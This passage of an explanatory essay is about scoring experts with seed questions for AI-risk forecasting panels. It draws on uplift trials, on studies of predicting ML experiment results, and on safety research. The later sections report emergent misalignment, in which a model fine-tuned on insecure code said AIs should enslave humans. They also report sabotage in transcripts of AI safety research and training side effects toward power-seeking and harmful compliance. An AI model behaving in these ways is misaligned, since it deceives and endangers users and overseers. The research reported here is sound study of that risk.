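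The second set of estimates was also much less spread out. Parry and colleagues suggest that the estimates converged because the respondents had seen the result and other people's forecasts. Since they saw both at once, it's unclear from the survey whether they learned from the evidence or just moved towards the panel's average.

The respondents also considered hypothetical results for a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a similar figure from an earlier survey, in which experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza.

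These answers imply that a tenfold rise in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, would raise the outbreak risk only about fourfold. That makes sense because an outbreak also requires an attempted attack or an accident, and the trial doesn't measure how often either happens. When the respondents learned the real result, they changed their forecasts of whether novices could complete a full virus-making protocol much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. The trial would therefore provide better calibration questions for a panel asked about novices' abilities than for one asked about outbreaks.

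The respondents may have given too much weight to one trial. In the second survey, their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and half of them forecast between 6% and 7.5%. But even with the same models and kind of participants, a repeat could easily produce 3% or 8% by chance. The models are also far better now. Progress on biology benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, so people who had just overestimated AI in the laboratory might well underestimate it next time.

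Few panels will have several trials like this to choose from. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to the METR post, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The post's author proposes running such trials about twice a year. At that rate, a panel would need five years to collect ten separate trials for its seed questions, and the early ones would concern models no longer in use.

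### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR's own trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 skilled programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on that task.

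The work took place between February and June 2025. When AI was available, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

While the trial was still under way, the researchers described it to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time per task by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. The programmers' own estimates implied a cut of 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

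Nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction, so averaging could not fix these forecasts. According to Becker and colleagues' summary of the forecasts, the most pessimistic machine-learning expert predicted no change. Weighting experts by how well they predicted this trial would simply have favoured whoever was least enthusiastic about AI.

The experts may have relied on earlier experiments, which would have been a reasonable place to start. Two studies of programmers doing set exercises had found speedups of 56% and 21%, which average 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts predicted. But the programmers in this trial knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both facts contributed to the slowdown. The forecasters had a detailed description of the trial, so a careful reader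 could have seen at least some reason to expect a smaller speedup than the earlier studies had found.

Predicting that AI would make no difference would have missed the result by 19 percentage points, compared with 57 for the machine-learning experts' average. The same prediction would also have been very accurate for the laboratory trial. As with the behavioural scientists who predicted less accurately than a rule that interventions have no effect, the comparison shows how little the experts' extra knowledge helped. But the no-difference rule can continue to outperform the experts only while AI makes little difference, which a panel on AI should not take for granted.

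METR told the forecasters that 25% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but this preliminary figure was too low, and the true share was 44%. The error probably doesn't explain the forecasters' optimism. Most people would expect inexperienced users to gain less from a tool, so the correct figure should have made the forecasts even more optimistic. One of the researchers replied on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that forecasters knew about the programmers' experience and were still far too optimistic. An organiser who scores experts on a seed question should still check that the description they saw was accurate, because a similar mistake could easily penalise the people who read it most carefully.

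The choice of scale can also change which forecast is closer to the result. In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The most pessimistic economist predicted 82% longer, an error of 63 percentage points. A forecaster who predicted a 38% cut got the direction wrong but was off by only 57 points. But METR had asked the experts for the time without AI divided by the time with it. On that scale the result was 0.84, the economist's forecast was 0.55 and the typical forecast was about 1.6, so the economist was much closer. An organiser who scores forecasts by their distance from the answer must therefore fix the scale in advance. Cooke's calibration score avoids the problem because it depends only on which interval the answer falls into.

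It would have required quantile forecasts, but METR asked for a single number. An expert who predicted a 30% cut might have thought a slowdown quite possible or almost inconceivable, and the data don't show which. METR offered most forecasters up to $50 for accuracy, but the payment fell to zero for anyone who predicted that AI would halve the time. Becker and colleagues note that this floor made the scoring rule improper.

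The programmers were wrong about AI's overall effect but good at judging which tasks suited it. Their estimates of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most, and it slowed them down more where they expected less help. A seed question about the average effect would give them a poor score, even though they would be useful on a panel advising on where to use AI.

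Even after finishing the tasks, the programmers still wrongly believed that AI had reduced their overall time by 20%. So an organiser shouldn't use self-reports to settle a seed question about productivity. This applies to METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, who said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. METR itself sees reasons to doubt the size of that effect.

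The trial's result is an uncertain guide to how AI affects other programmers. A 2026 reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, models the effects of AI as varying from study to study as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. It puts the probability that the average effect is a slowdown at only 66% to 79%, depending on the assumptions. With variation like that in economics, AI's average effect could be anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase. An expert who was wrong about the 16 people in this trial could therefore still have been roughly right about programmers in general. A seed question has to be about the measured result, because that is all anyone can check, but it may give such an expert a low score.

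Different groups forecast the two trials, so the results can't show whether the people who foresaw the laboratory result would also have foreseen this one. An organiser would most like to know this, and finding out would require a record like the Social Science Prediction Platform's.

### Why METR distrusted its next result

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

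The main problem was that programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the experiment because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

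METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long they had spent on any one task, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) analysed the same data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, rising to 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial gain. The programmers' forecasts about particular tasks therefore seem to have stayed informative despite the experiment's flaws.

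Suppose a panel had used this experiment as a seed question, and one expert had predicted a 30% cut in time while another had predicted 5%. The published figure for the new programmers would have favoured the second expert, even if the first was right about how much AI was helping. The question could therefore have given more weight to the wrong expert, despite meeting the basic requirements for a seed. Organisers can guard against this by agreeing in advance to drop a question if the researchers say their data are unreliable.

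The original trial had some of the same trouble. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

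This figure measures the gain from using one model instead of another, while the 19% slowdown of 2025 measured the effect of having AI at all, so the two can't be compared directly. As fewer people agree to work without AI, trials that compare two models may become the easiest uplift trials to run, and so the easiest to turn into seed questions for a panel. Experts who answered these questions well would have shown that they can judge how much a better model adds, which is closer to forecasting AI progress than to estimating what an unaided person could do.

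## How well people and AI models predict machine-learning results

Machine-learning experiments could supply far more seed questions than uplift trials, which study people using AI and can take a year. Researchers run machine-learning experiments every day, and most produce a number that anyone can check. But these questions can only help identify whose judgment to trust if some experts predict the results better than others, and the little evidence on that is discouraging.

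### Experts against a coin toss

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a chatbot (bypassing its safety training). Each item describes both ideas and lists at least three benchmarks on which researchers compared them. The forecaster predicts which idea won on more of the benchmarks.

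Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing and assigned five to each of five topics, including reasoning and alignment. Of them, 68% had published on their topic. The groups judged 45 pairs in total, and each person spent about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance.

In the key-pressing experiment, averaging the academics' forecasts made them much more accurate. Combining forecasts can't help if they contain almost no information, and the researchers' forecasts seem to have contained very little. The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

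The best researcher on each topic did better, with a combined accuracy of 60%. Wen and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they picked these people after seeing the answers. The score isn't evidence that any of them had real skill, because the best of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get about 69% on average, or somewhat less if their guesses tended to match. An organiser who gave all the weight to each group's top scorer could easily have been rewarding luck.

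The study doesn't prove that experts predict results poorly. It tested them on only 45 pairs, so the expert groups' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also unusually hard. Wen and colleagues' AI system got 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% on these 45. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs with a tool for finding relevant papers.

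That was still seven more correct answers than the experts' vote. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the system's lead over the experts is less certain than its lead over chance on the full set. However, the scoring was stricter for the system, because its answer counted as wrong unless it chose the same idea when the two descriptions swapped places.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, to rule out its having already seen the results. Implementing each idea and comparing it with a baseline had taken researchers an average of 103 hours. Excluding ties, the system got 21 of 33 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. These items are the closest in the study to pending experiments, because nobody could have looked up the results, but no experts predicted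 them.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also had success with fine-tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from the benchmark rankings on the website PapersWithCode. A small fine-tuned model picked the better-performing idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 71% when the ideas' scores were about one standard deviation apart, and about 85% when they were two or three standard deviations apart.

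On topics outside language processing, such as speech synthesis, the small model's accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. That still beats guessing, which would score 25% because an answer counted as correct only if the model gave it in both orders. The small model's 77.1% score probably overstates how well it would forecast new work, since the training and test ideas came from the same years.

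### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a more recent project, hired stronger experts but tested a different skill, designing experiments. Its 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were given eight research problems, including how to choose training data for a language model. Each expert described an experiment in words, an AI coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the expert then designed the next experiment, repeating this process within a budget of 40 hours of GPU time.

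AI models attempted the same problems with the same coding agent. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much compute each model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

TasteVal scores people on which experiments they choose and doesn't require them to predict the results beforehand. A researcher who expects every idea to work can therefore score well by quickly dropping the ones that fail, even though their probability estimates would be poor. TasteVal does base its scores on real results, whereas the similarly named *TASTE* by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measures agreement with safety researchers' opinions of research proposals.

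In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs of the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Knowing how noisy a result is should help a forecaster choose better-calibrated 5% and 95% values for a quantile forecast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that people or models had proposed. They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the same attempt. On this scale, assuming that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61, and assuming it would equal the best so far gave 0.56. They reran some of the experiments and estimated that noise alone would cause an error of at least 0.21. Models' error is now about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

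The experts did not make these predictions. If each had given three quantiles before every experiment, TasteVal would have produced a large set of experimental-outcome items and shown whether the people who chose experiments well also predicted their results well. The models' progress gives a reason to doubt that the two skills are linked. Their efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. The two scales are hard to compare, but the skills don't seem to be improving together.

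### How well current models predict the size of a change

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked for numerical predictions rather than predictions of which option would win. They started with eight old competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, including identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they chose a working solution of middling quality. An AI model then proposed and implemented four separate changes to it, and proposed two further changes to each of the four new solutions.

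Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3) each produced 12 ideas for each of the eight tasks. Of these 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results. To get a mixture of good and bad outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to make it worse. The bad ideas had to be ones that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith.

The tasks use different measures, so a change of 0.01 could be large on one and trivial on another. Bansal and colleagues therefore divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task, and reversed the sign where a lower score is better. A result of +1σ is an improvement as large as the spread of the changes on that task.

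Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the code, its current score, the idea and the edits that implemented it. In this table, R² is the share of variance that the predictions and results have in common. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | R² | Slope of predicted on actual change | Slope of actual on predicted change | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
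| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

Roughly 43% of the ideas improved the score, so someone who always predicted a worse score would get the direction right at most 57% of the time. Every model beat that, but even the best, Opus 5.5, made some large mistakes. For example, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, to make the dog-breed classifier worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a change of −1.29σ, but the classifier improved by 1.00σ.

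Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slope of 0.61 that even Opus 5.5 underestimates large changes. When a change of 2σ occurred, it had typically predicted about 1.2σ. It does underestimate them, but so would a well-calibrated forecaster who lacked some of the relevant information. Nobody can foresee every large change, so the largest ones will usually exceed the forecasts.

To find out whether forecasts are too big or too small, an organiser has to start from the forecasts and see what followed. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual changes, the two possible slopes are

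slope of predicted on actual = r × (spread of predictions / spread of results)

slope of actual on predicted = r × (spread of results / spread of predictions).

Multiplying the two slopes gives r², which is R². For Opus 5.5 the second slope is therefore 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When it predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ, so its predictions were too large. The other four models' predictions were also too large. Vivalt suggests halving social scientists' forecasts to correct this kind of error, but Opus 5.5 would need a much smaller correction. The difference between the slopes matters for experts too, because an organiser who relied on the first slope would stretch forecasts that need shrinking.

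Models' accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. If experts vary as much, the weights given to a panel's members could depend on which two or three tasks the organiser happened to choose. Each experiment ran only once, so some of the apparent prediction error is noise in the results.

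The experimental results didn't depend much on which model wrote the code. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 of the 66 pairs of results were within 0.25σ of each other. The exceptions included vague ideas that left important choices to the programmer, such as which extra data to use. A seed question about a machine-learning experiment therefore needs to specify the settings precisely.

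### What records of past experiments add

Bansal and colleagues tested models on tasks for which the models had no earlier results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such results help models make predictions. It defines a "research world model" as a model that predicts what a proposed change will do in a particular experimental set-up. The study used 2,653 experiments in nine set-ups, covering language-model training and ways to make language models run faster.

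The predictions were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the results is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the real order. Across five set-ups, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without past records and 0.77 after reading records from the same set-up. In a separate test on five set-ups for training language models, records from other set-ups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

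Having the records mattered more than having a better model. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one set-up, the worst model with the records (0.64) beat the best model without them (0.62). Making Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. *MLE-World* (2026) also suggests that experience helps. A model that had learned from earlier program runs correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model.

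If the same holds for people, seed questions about machine-learning experiments will favour whoever has seen the most similar runs. An engineer with access to a company's internal results could easily outscore a more thoughtful outsider. That may be fine if the target question is about the next year of progress at such companies, but a high score earned this way is a poor reason to trust the engineer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe. Giving every expert the same file of past results would reduce the engineer's advantage.

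The records improved the models' rankings of changes more than their estimates of effect size. When the records came from other set-ups, the average error fell by only about 7%, and it rose in one of the five set-ups. Experience with other set-ups seems to be a better guide to which changes will help than to how much they will help.

### Comparisons from other sciences

AI models have done well against people at predicting social science results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, equalling or beating human forecasters. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts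 at predicting the results of a large study of emotions and gender.

Results in natural science are harder for both people and models to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They got about 80% right when they thought the result could be predicted without running the experiment, and about 5% when they thought it couldn't. The models were right only about 20% of the time even when their confidence was very high.

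Of the results on human forecasters, this is the most encouraging for a panel organiser. The experts and the models would have scored about the same on a test that only counts right answers, which would have hidden the experts' advantage. Quantile forecasts can reveal it, because an expert who knows that a result is unpredictable can give a wide range. It is unclear whether current models have caught up.

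Laboratory results are still difficult for newer models to predict. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank experimental conditions by their measured results, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. The best agent's average rank correlation was 0.478 on 100 tasks from published papers. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, most agents did significantly better than chance.

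### Picking a winner is not estimating a size

The studies with pairs of ideas test only whether a forecaster can rank two outcomes, not how well the forecaster can predict the gap between them. If two methods score 62% and 60% on a benchmark, an expert who expected 63% and 61% gets the same mark as one who expected 95% and 40%, because both picked the winner.

Asking for a probability as well would let the organiser use the Brier score and check whether the expert's confidence was justified. But an expert can be rightly 90% sure that one method will win without knowing by how much. Pairwise seeds would therefore suit a panel that has to choose between two safeguards, but they are a weaker test for one that has to estimate how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success.

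An organiser can test both skills by asking for a quantile forecast of the difference. For example, an expert might give a 5% chance that method A's lead over method B will be below −3 percentage points, a 50% chance that it will be below 2, and a 95% chance that it will be below 8. The middle value shows which method the expert favours, and the range shows how large a difference she thinks plausible.

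Asking experts to forecast the size of the difference also makes close results less of a problem. In a pairwise question, a lead of a tenth of a point decides the whole mark, even if it is only noise. All five of Bansal and colleagues' models got the direction right more often when changes smaller than 0.25σ were left out. The organiser can't leave out close pairs when an experiment is pending, because nobody knows the gap yet, but an expert who forecasts a difference near zero can still get credit for a near tie.

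### Experts who consult a model

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. An expert answering 15 seed questions at home could therefore get good answers by asking an AI forecaster. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 14 teams of students and other adults made forecasts with the help of a language model, and some members adopted its answers with little reasoning of their own.

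If an expert copies a model's answers to the seed questions, those questions measure the model's skill, but the expert gets the resulting weight. The expert might then answer the target question from their own views, which the seed questions never tested. Alexander considers it an open question how well AI forecasters will do on less traditional questions, so even an expert who used the model throughout might not deserve the weight.

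If the organiser wants to know how well a person and a model do together, a test without AI models would be artificial, because experts use them in their normal work. But ten experts who submit a model's answer add nothing to it, and the organiser could have asked the model directly at far lower cost. Having the experts use different models would only partly help. The agents that Tu and colleagues tested agreed with one another more (0.52) than with the measured results (0.33), which suggests that they share many of their errors.

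Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and a panel could set a similar rule. But an organiser would struggle to enforce it on people working at home, so every seed question also needs a model's forecast as a baseline. The model should get the same materials as the experts, on the same day, and give the same three quantiles. Its prompt needs careful wording. For example, a prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) specifies the median result of a single run, not a best case or an average over several runs.

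The organiser can then compare each expert with the baseline question by question. Answers that closely track the model's add little, whether the expert copied the model or reasoned in the same way. An expert who clearly beats the model has contributed something the organiser couldn't have got from it. An expert who is only as accurate as the model can still improve the panel's average if the two make different errors.

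A weak baseline would make the experts look better than they are. In Bansal and colleagues' test, R² ranged from 0.49 for the best model to 0.13 for the worst, and Wang and colleagues found that past records made a large difference. So the organiser should use the strongest model available and give it any relevant results. The strongest model may not be usable for questions about biological risk. In Tu and colleagues' study, most runs of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended in safety refusals, mainly on chemistry, biology and medicine, so the baseline for a question like the one about the novices' laboratory trial might have to come from a less capable model.

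## What forecasts of safety experiments have shown

Safety experiments examine how a model behaves after some training or in some test, such as whether it starts lying to its users, whereas most machine-learning experiments measure how well a model or method performs. (The novices' laboratory trial was also a safety experiment, but it measured what people could do with AI.) A panel on the risk of AI systems turning against people has reason to want seed questions about such experiments, because predicting either the risk or the results requires judging how training shapes behaviour. But few people have forecast these experiments, and the best-known survey was about a result that had already surprised the researchers who found it.

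### The emergent misalignment survey

In early 2025 a team that included Owain Evans, director of the nonprofit TruthfulAI, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs are superior to humans and should enslave them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Researchers use the term **emergent misalignment** for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

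Evans describes the control experiments in a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The harmful answers disappeared when the training code was secure. They mostly disappeared when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it to be, for a computer security class. Weaker models showed much less of the effect.

Before publishing, the team ran what Evans calls "a little survey" of researchers who did not know the results. The blogger thezvi quotes his description in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Respondents read a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment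 Is Hard*, describe the survey as pre-registered and take its outcome as a sign of how poorly researchers understand what models learn from training.

Hiding the real results in a list was sensible, because someone asked only about insecure code would have guessed that something odd had happened. But surprise ratings can't be scored as probabilities. An expert who calls a result highly surprising might have given it a 15% chance, for a Brier score of 0.72, or a 1% chance, for a score of 0.98. And if nearly everyone on a panel is surprised, as with the forecasts of METR's programmer trial, the question does little to show whose judgment is better.

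When the paper came out, some people on Twitter called the result obvious. Because of the survey, Evans could reply that researchers had not expected it when asked in advance. One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had earlier predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. thezvi calls this prediction correct but gives it little credit, presumably because so many different results would have fitted it. A seed question needs an answer that could clearly prove the expert wrong.

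### How much the details matter

Forecasting questions about emergent misalignment are hard to write because the size of the effect depends on details that a short description would leave out. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the questions used for the main results, but only about 6% of the time on a preregistered set. An open model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 6% of questions, while similar models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice did so up to 40% of the time.

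The format of the training data also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

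An expert who correctly predicted that training on insecure code would make a model misaligned could still badly misjudge the percentage of misaligned answers. An organiser has to specify settings such as the model, the training examples, the test questions and the rule for calling an answer misaligned.

### Why published surprises make bad seed questions

Researchers have little reason to survey their colleagues about a result that everyone expected, and it is the strange results that become famous. For example, Evans's group trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The group found this by accident, and it doesn't happen with every model. In another experiment, training a model on about 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography led it to adopt his identity and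 politics.

If an organiser collected seed questions from papers like these, the strange result would be the correct answer to every question, so an expert could get an excellent score by always predicting it.

Suppose researchers run 20 experiments, four give surprising results, and only those four become seed questions. One forecaster gives every experiment a 20% chance of a surprising result, and another gives every experiment an 80% chance. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64 when the result is surprising and 0.2² = 0.04 when it isn't, which averages (4 × 0.64 + 16 × 0.04) / 20 = 0.16 over all 20 experiments.

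| Forecast every time | Brier score on the 4 seeds | Brier score on all 20 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The person who says 20% is perfectly calibrated, since four out of 20 is 20%, but looks by far the worst on the seeds. The person who says 80% looks very good on the seeds but does worse than a constant 50% on the full set.

Adding a few ordinary results to a set of surprising ones is not enough to correct the scores. With four of each, a forecaster who always says 20% ties with one who always says 80%, at a Brier score of 0.34. A different scoring rule wouldn't help either, because when every answer is yes, whoever says 100% scores best under any rule that rewards accuracy. Cooke's quantile method has a similar weakness. A well-calibrated expert's 5%-to-95% ranges should miss about two answers in 20, but a set of surprises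 will contain far too many of those misses and so favour experts who give enormous ranges.

This bias would probably carry over to the target question. Someone who always expects training to corrupt a model may also think a catastrophe is likely, so seed questions drawn from famous safety results could favor such people and raise the panel's estimate of the risk. Questions drawn from famous uplift trials could lower the estimate, because AI helped less than expected in both the laboratory trial and METR's first programmer trial.

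Committing to the seed questions before anyone has seen a result, and then scoring all of them, even those with dull answers, prevents experiments from being picked for their results. The experiments will still be ones that somebody thought worth running.

### Forecasts made before the results

A few safety projects have collected forecasts early enough to avoid this problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers and ten AI models predicted the main findings of each of six experiments before it was run. Both the researchers and the models were often wrong, even though the human forecasters always included the researcher running the experiment. The researchers submitted only 22 forecast reports in total, far too few to tell which of them were better forecasters.

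*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested forecasts from an automated method, not from experts, but its history shows why the commitment to registered forecasts has to be strict. On 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers registered numerical predictions of how the model would behave in real use. On 20 April, before looking at the outcomes, they replaced these with predictions from an improved version of their method. After looking at the outcomes, they corrected some of the inputs to the analysis.

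For one of the researchers' two hypotheses, the p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. Only the March forecasts missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The corrections may well have been right, but the researchers made them knowing the outcomes, so the paper says the final figure should not count as confirmation. A panel organiser who corrects a seed question after the answer is known faces the same problem, because almost any correction will help some experts and hurt others.

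### Thousands of questions about training

Running a large, systematic set of experiments and asking about all of them also avoids collecting only surprises. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) has more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions covering 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question is whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase one of these behaviours, by more than harmless training would. The answer was yes for about 22% of the questions in the test set.

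A forecaster who always said 22% would get a Brier score of about 0.17 on that set. Always answering no is right 78% of the time, so Chen and colleagues also report the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen yes case than to a randomly chosen no case. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and perfect ranking scores 1.

Leading AI models that only read the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A method that split the problem into parts scored 0.80. In this method, an AI model read the dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly the data pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how often the behaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model being tested already showed it. The method's Brier score was 0.134, somewhat better than forecasting 22% every time.

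No human experts answered these questions, so we don't know whether they would have beaten the models. The formula would be a hard baseline for experts to beat if a panel used questions like these. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, which they call a proxy for what a model does in open conversation. Many of the datasets contained bad behaviour that the researchers had added on purpose, so the 22% is weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong.

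*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. The researchers strengthened one trait in a model and measured the change in all the others. Some side effects would be hard to guess. Training models to cooperate made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience often made them seek more power.

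Claude Opus 5.5 forecast these side effects without seeing any results. For models trained on example answers, its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes. Predictions based on correlations between similar traits in human psychology did about as well, at 0.32. Instructing a model to display the trait and measuring what else changed gave better predictions, at 0.58. The best predictor, at 0.71, was what had happened when the researchers trained other models in the same way.

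These figures fit what Wang and colleagues found for ordinary machine-learning experiments, where records of past results improved forecasts more than a better model did. They also suggest that the result of a small version of the experiment on another model could serve as an inexpensive baseline for experts.

Emergent misalignment now looks less mysterious than it did to the people surveyed. Li and colleagues took a model before its harmful training and compared its internal representations of the training examples with those of 822 test prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They report the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the pattern held across many layers.

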